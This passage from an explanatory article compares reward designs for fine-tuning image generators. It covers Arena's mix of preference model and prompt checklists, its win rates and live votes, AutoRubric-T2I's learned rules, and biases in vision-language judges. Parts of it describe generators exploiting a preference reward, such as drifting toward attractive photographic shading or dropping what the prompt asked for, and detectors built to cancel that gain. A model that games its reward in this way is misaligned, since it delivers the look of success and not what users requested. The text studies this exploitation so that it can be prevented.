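One of the study's own prompts asks for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The prompt is strict, with 16 questions on its content checklist and five on its constraint checklist. Suppose the generator leaves out the cassettes and shades everything like a photograph. With invented scores, the calculation could go like this:

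1. **Content.** The picture has no cassettes, so the question of whether they are part of the mandala fails as well. The question about colouring-book style also gets a "no". That leaves 13 of 16, or 0.81. If the batch averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.125, $z_{\text{content}}$ is 0.5.
2. **Constraints.** One question asks whether the mandala consists of all four objects, and another whether the picture avoids photographic rendering. Both fail, which leaves 3 of 5, or 0.6. With an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, $z_{\text{constraint}}$ is −1.
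3. **Preference.** The shading looks attractive, and $z_{\text{pref}}$ is 1.5.
4. **Sum without detectors.** The reward is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.0, so training would probably encourage more pictures like this one.
5. **Sum with detectors.** The picture looks more photographic than the base model's version. The detector cancels the 1.5, and the reward falls to −0.5.

If $z_{\text{pref}}$ had been −0.4, the detector would have left it alone.

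This picture loses three answers because three questions happen to mention the missing cassettes. Its score therefore depends a good deal on how a language model splits up the prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that no human annotators audited the content questions.

### Win rates against the base model

The researchers tested the recipe mainly on FLUX.2 [dev]. For each of 1,000 further prompts from Arena users, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generator's picture with the base model's. It saw each pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. In this table, 0.5 means parity with the base model:

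| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's published mixture | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| Content checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference model only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Both | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Both, with gated constraints | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| The same, with detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Averaged weights of the last two | 0.660 | 0.572 |

Training on the preference model and the content checklist together clearly beat the base model, but training on either alone did not. With the preference model alone, the pictures stayed attractive but lost more and more of what the prompts had asked for. With the checklist alone, the pictures lost detail and, unexpectedly, some of the requested styles and scenery.

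The top row suggests that mixing scores without much thought is risky. That recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with periods of extra training on GenEval and on lettering, so it mixes preference models with automated metrics. It did worst under Gemini. However, the scores it uses are older and weaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from the way it combined them.

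Other experiments in the Arena study changed only how it combined the preference model with automated metrics. When the constraint checklist applied to every prompt, the Gemini win rate fell from 0.642 to 0.605, and some backgrounds became flat white. Giving a bonus for passing the detectors, instead of cancelling the reward for failing them, lowered the win rate from 0.635 to 0.526.

The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator handled badly. The version without them clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts, and the version with them clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups. The researchers therefore averaged the weight changes from the two runs, which produced the best result in the table.

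The benefit of gated constraints is less certain than the Gemini column suggests. There was almost no gain for GPT-5.4 (0.557 to 0.561). When PickScore replaced Arena's own preference model, the pattern reversed, with a large gain for GPT-5.4 (0.537 to 0.611) and hardly any for Gemini (0.577 to 0.581).

Ideogram 4 is a smaller generator that is strong at lettering. Training damaged its lettering, so the researchers added a reward for it to the recipe. A vision-language model transcribes the text in each image without seeing the prompt, and a program compares the transcript with the words requested in the prompt. Training on only the preference model and this reward gave a Gemini win rate of just 0.266. Adding the full set of checklists raised it to 0.553. Ideogram 4 was the better generator to begin with, so training on a score that didn't measure its strengths could do more damage.

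### Do more votes help?

More votes made a better reward, though the gains were uneven. The researchers took copies of their preference model from different points in its training and fine-tuned FLUX.2 [dev] with each, using both checklists:

| Votes seen by the preference model | Gemini win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| All, about 5.6 million | 0.642 |

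The first 100,000 votes account for most of the improvement. The smallest model, which saw 10,000 votes, is also a weak point of comparison. Each update used about 1,000 votes, so it was updated only about ten times. Several passes over the same votes might have improved it.

It is also unclear whether Arena's model, trained on five million votes, is better than PickScore, trained on 584,000. With averaged weights, the results from Arena's model scored higher with Gemini as the judge (0.660 against 0.626), while those from PickScore scored higher with GPT-5.4 (0.623 against 0.572). A developer without access to Arena's votes can evidently get much of the benefit by combining a free preference model released in 2023 with good checklists. The researchers also tried PickScore with a tenth of the prompts, which they plan to release, and still reached 0.615 under Gemini.

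### The live vote

The version of FLUX.2 [dev] with averaged weights gained 69 points in Arena's blind votes (from 1132.8 to 1202.1), enough to win about 60 per cent of votes against the base model. The version with gated constraints but no averaging reached 1190.3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the averaged version's gain lies between roughly 50 and 88 points, or 57 to 62 per cent of votes. Gemini's 66 per cent was therefore somewhat too high and GPT-5.4's 57 per cent about right, as far as tests on different prompts can be compared.

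The live vote is the strongest part of the study, but it doesn't show whether preference models should replace automated metrics or be combined with them, because Arena reports no live score for a generator trained on the preference model alone or on a checklist alone. So far, the evidence that the combination beats either one alone comes from two AI judges.

Each training recipe also ran with only one random seed, so differences of two or three points between recipes may be luck. The researchers saved five checkpoints per run and reported the best one, which they picked on the same 1,000 prompts used to calculate the win rates. This slightly inflates every win rate in the table. A test on 791 outside prompts kept the main ranking but shrank the gaps: 0.527 for the preference model alone, 0.336 for the content checklist alone, 0.556 for both, 0.563 with gated constraints and 0.601 with averaged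 weights. Combining the two kinds of score still beat using either alone, but the constraints added almost nothing.

All six authors list Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, as an affiliation. Blind voting makes it hard for a voter to favour Arena, but an outside group would have to rely on the company to repeat the test. More importantly, the training votes came from the same site as the test votes, so the shop owner can learn less from the test. The training prompts were not much like hers either. The researchers used a language model to filter out prompts that were very short or not in English, and instructed it to avoid marketing and logo requests, although at least one logo request got into the evaluation prompts.

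### Learning the checklist from people's choices

Arena's checklists come from the prompt, so they contain nothing about what people like. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, derive a checklist from human choices instead. Two of the four authors also worked on the Arena study. Their method produces about 20 rules that apply to every prompt:

1. Select 256 preference pairs with varied prompts and fairly clear winners.
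2. Have Gemini 3 Flash explain why people chose each winner, and turn the explanations into general rules.
3. Have a vision-language judge check every image against every rule, and record the probability of a "yes".
4. Fit a weight for each rule so that the weighted sum predicts people's choices. A penalty on large weights removes rules that add little.
5. Find pairs that the rules still rank wrongly, write new rules from them, and repeat for up to ten rounds.

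The score of an image is then

$$s=\sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the image satisfies rule $j$ and $w_j$ is the rule's weight. VisionReward's score has nearly the same form, but people wrote its questions and fitting its weights took 44,000 choices.

Kao and colleagues tested the rules on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, whose image pairs have winners that experts agree on. These are the results with rules learned from PickScore's data:

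| How the judge works | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates each image alone, ties count half | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Compares two images directly | 59.4 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| Checks each image against the rules | 62.4 | 67.7 | 71.4 |

HPSv3, which learned from over a million comparisons, scored 59.4 per cent on the same test, so a judge can do well with only 256 well-chosen pairs. But HPSv3 did much better on its own test set, scoring 74.0 per cent against 63.9 per cent for the small judge with rules learned from the same source. The rules also help Gemini less than they help the weaker judges, perhaps because Gemini already applies similar criteria.

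The rules are in plain English, so anyone can check what the method has learned, and some of it is alarming. Under one set, the judge should favour composition and atmosphere over object counts and correct lettering if the picture looks much better overall. Another gives substantial weight to backgrounds that suit the mood of the subject "rather than a sterile studio background", which would count against the picture the shop owner asked for. The rule with the most weight in that set concerns the texture of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean", and probably comes from a handful of the 256 pairs.

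A conventional preference model may well have learned the same preferences, but nobody can identify them in its weights or remove them. With AutoRubric-T2I, a developer could delete the rule about studio backgrounds.

Kao and colleagues found that rules learned from preference data worked better as a reward than preference models trained on the same sources. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured prompt-following on the long prompts of UniGenBench++. Training on HPSv3 lowered the score from 64.0 to 62.6, while training on rules learned from HPSv3's data raised it to 66.9. Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the version trained on rules 44.8 per cent of the time, when an even split would be 25 per cent. Twenty prompts is a small sample, even with thirty people judging the images.

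The main drawback is that the judge has to check every image 20 times. Kao and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 times as much computation as a preference model built on a vision-language model.

AutoRubric-T2I's rules cover only general qualities such as good lighting, while Arena's checklists cover only what a particular prompt requires, such as a blue mug. AutoRubric-T2I is therefore closer to a readable preference model than to a combination of a preference model and an automated metric. It could in principle replace the preference model in Arena's formula, though neither study tried this.

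### Can vision-language judges stand in for people?

Both methods rely on a vision-language judge in training, and the Arena researchers also used judges to decide which reward worked best. If such judges were as good as people, a developer might not need human votes or a separate preference model.

Preference models are not yet as accurate as people. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text-to-image generation and three related tasks, people picked the expert-approved answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Wizwand's *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2* (2026), a table of collected results dated May, gives scores for the text-to-image pairs. Two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, score 75.1 and 70.5 per cent, while two preference models, HPSv3 and PickScore, score 60.2 and 58.6. Gemini leads the preference models by about 15 points, but it still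 gets more than one pair in five wrong even with an added method, labelled only "ARR", that raises its score to 78.9. Accuracy also varies with the prompts. The *Multimodal RewardBench 2* supplement reports the lowest accuracy, between 47 and 66 per cent, on prompts from WISE, a test that requires knowledge of the world.

Mainly the large closed vision-language models outperform preference models, and their lead is fairly new. Chen et al. tested an earlier generation of judges in *MJ-Bench* and found that small scoring models gave better feedback on prompt fit and image quality than open vision-language models, though the open models were better at spotting unsafe or biased content. When comparing images without rules in Kao and colleagues' test, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B still only matched HPSv3.

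Two good judges can also disagree about whether training improved a model. In the Arena study, a version of Ideogram 4 trained with the preference model and the content checklist won 40 per cent of comparisons with the base model according to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 58 per cent according to GPT-5.4. A developer who used only one of these judges could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

#### A worse image can change the winner

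A judge's choice between two images should not depend on a third image that is worse than both. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found that it often does when the judge sees all the images at once. They asked a judge to pick the best of three good images (A, B and C) for the same prompt, then added a fourth image that the judge had already ranked below A and B, and asked again. In one example, the judge confidently chose A from the three but switched to B when the fourth image was one made for an unrelated prompt.

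To measure the effect, they tried up to 50 different worse images for each set of three and checked whether the winner depended on which one they added. Some changes of winner are noise, so they repeated the test with 50 almost identical copies of a single worse image. Across five open judges, the different images changed the winner in 34 to 46 per cent of sets, and the copies did so in 9 to 18 per cent. The gap for each judge was between 22 and 31 percentage points.

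These figures come from a deliberate search through 50 images. Adding a single image changed the winner about as often as adding one of the copies, or even a plain grey square. Shoppers, too, are known to change their choice between two products when a shop adds a worse third one. But fine-tuning compares images in groups for thousands of prompts, so small inconsistencies have many chances to affect the reward. The order of the images matters even more. When the judge compared eight images together, shuffling them changed its top choice in 62.5 per cent of groups.

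Chang and colleagues avoid most of this by never showing the judge more than two images. Their method, Swap-Pair, asks about each pair in both orders and adds the judge's log-odds for the two orders. If the log-odds for image A are 0.9 when A comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, the sum is 0.6 and A wins, whereas counting votes would give a tie. Any fixed advantage for the first position cancels out in the sum. Each image's reward is the number of others it beats. Adding images to a group hardly ever changed the winner with Swap-Pair. However, the method needs 56 questions instead of one for a group of eight images, which nearly doubled the time for each training step.

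Chang and colleagues also had people judge the generators they trained this way, so their study is one of the few that directly test a general judge against a preference model as the reward. Five raters compared images for 300 prompts. They chose the generator trained with Swap-Pair over one trained on HPSv2.1 in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, and over one trained on PickScore in 56.5 per cent. So a carefully prompted small open judge can be a better reward than an older preference model. The study doesn't include a preference model as large or as recent as Arena's.

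#### Judges rarely call a tie

Vision-language judges may also report differences where people see none. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied the cultural values that generated images convey, such as equality or hierarchy between a teacher and students. In one part of the study, three people and three vision-language judges said which image in each of 60 pairs expressed a given value more strongly. A majority of the people answered "about the same" for 30 pairs, while a majority of the judges did so for only five. For the 30 pairs where the people chose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22.

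The question was about the strength of a value, not about which image people liked, so the numbers may not carry over to preference. If the pattern does carry over, it matters for training, because methods such as Flow-GRPO can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in reward. Using several judges might not help, because a vote corrects mistakes that one judge makes alone, and the judges in this study mostly made the same mistakes. They agreed with one another 74 per cent of the time, but their majority matched the people's majority only 38 per cent of the time.

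#### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness

A higher score on a benchmark for judges also does not guarantee a better reward. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scorers to rate a true caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence turned blue. Two scorers trained on different halves of this material did about equally well on a standard benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points at recognising invented details in a description. They then retrained a scorer on mistakes made by the model it was meant to improve. The retrained scorer did worse on every benchmark tested, but it raised the share of generated images that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points.

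Most of the experiments concerned captions rather than pictures, but the result makes sense for image generators too, since a reward has to rank images from a single generator. Before using a preference model or metric in training, a developer would benefit from comparing its choices with people's on a few hundred pairs of images from the generator being trained.
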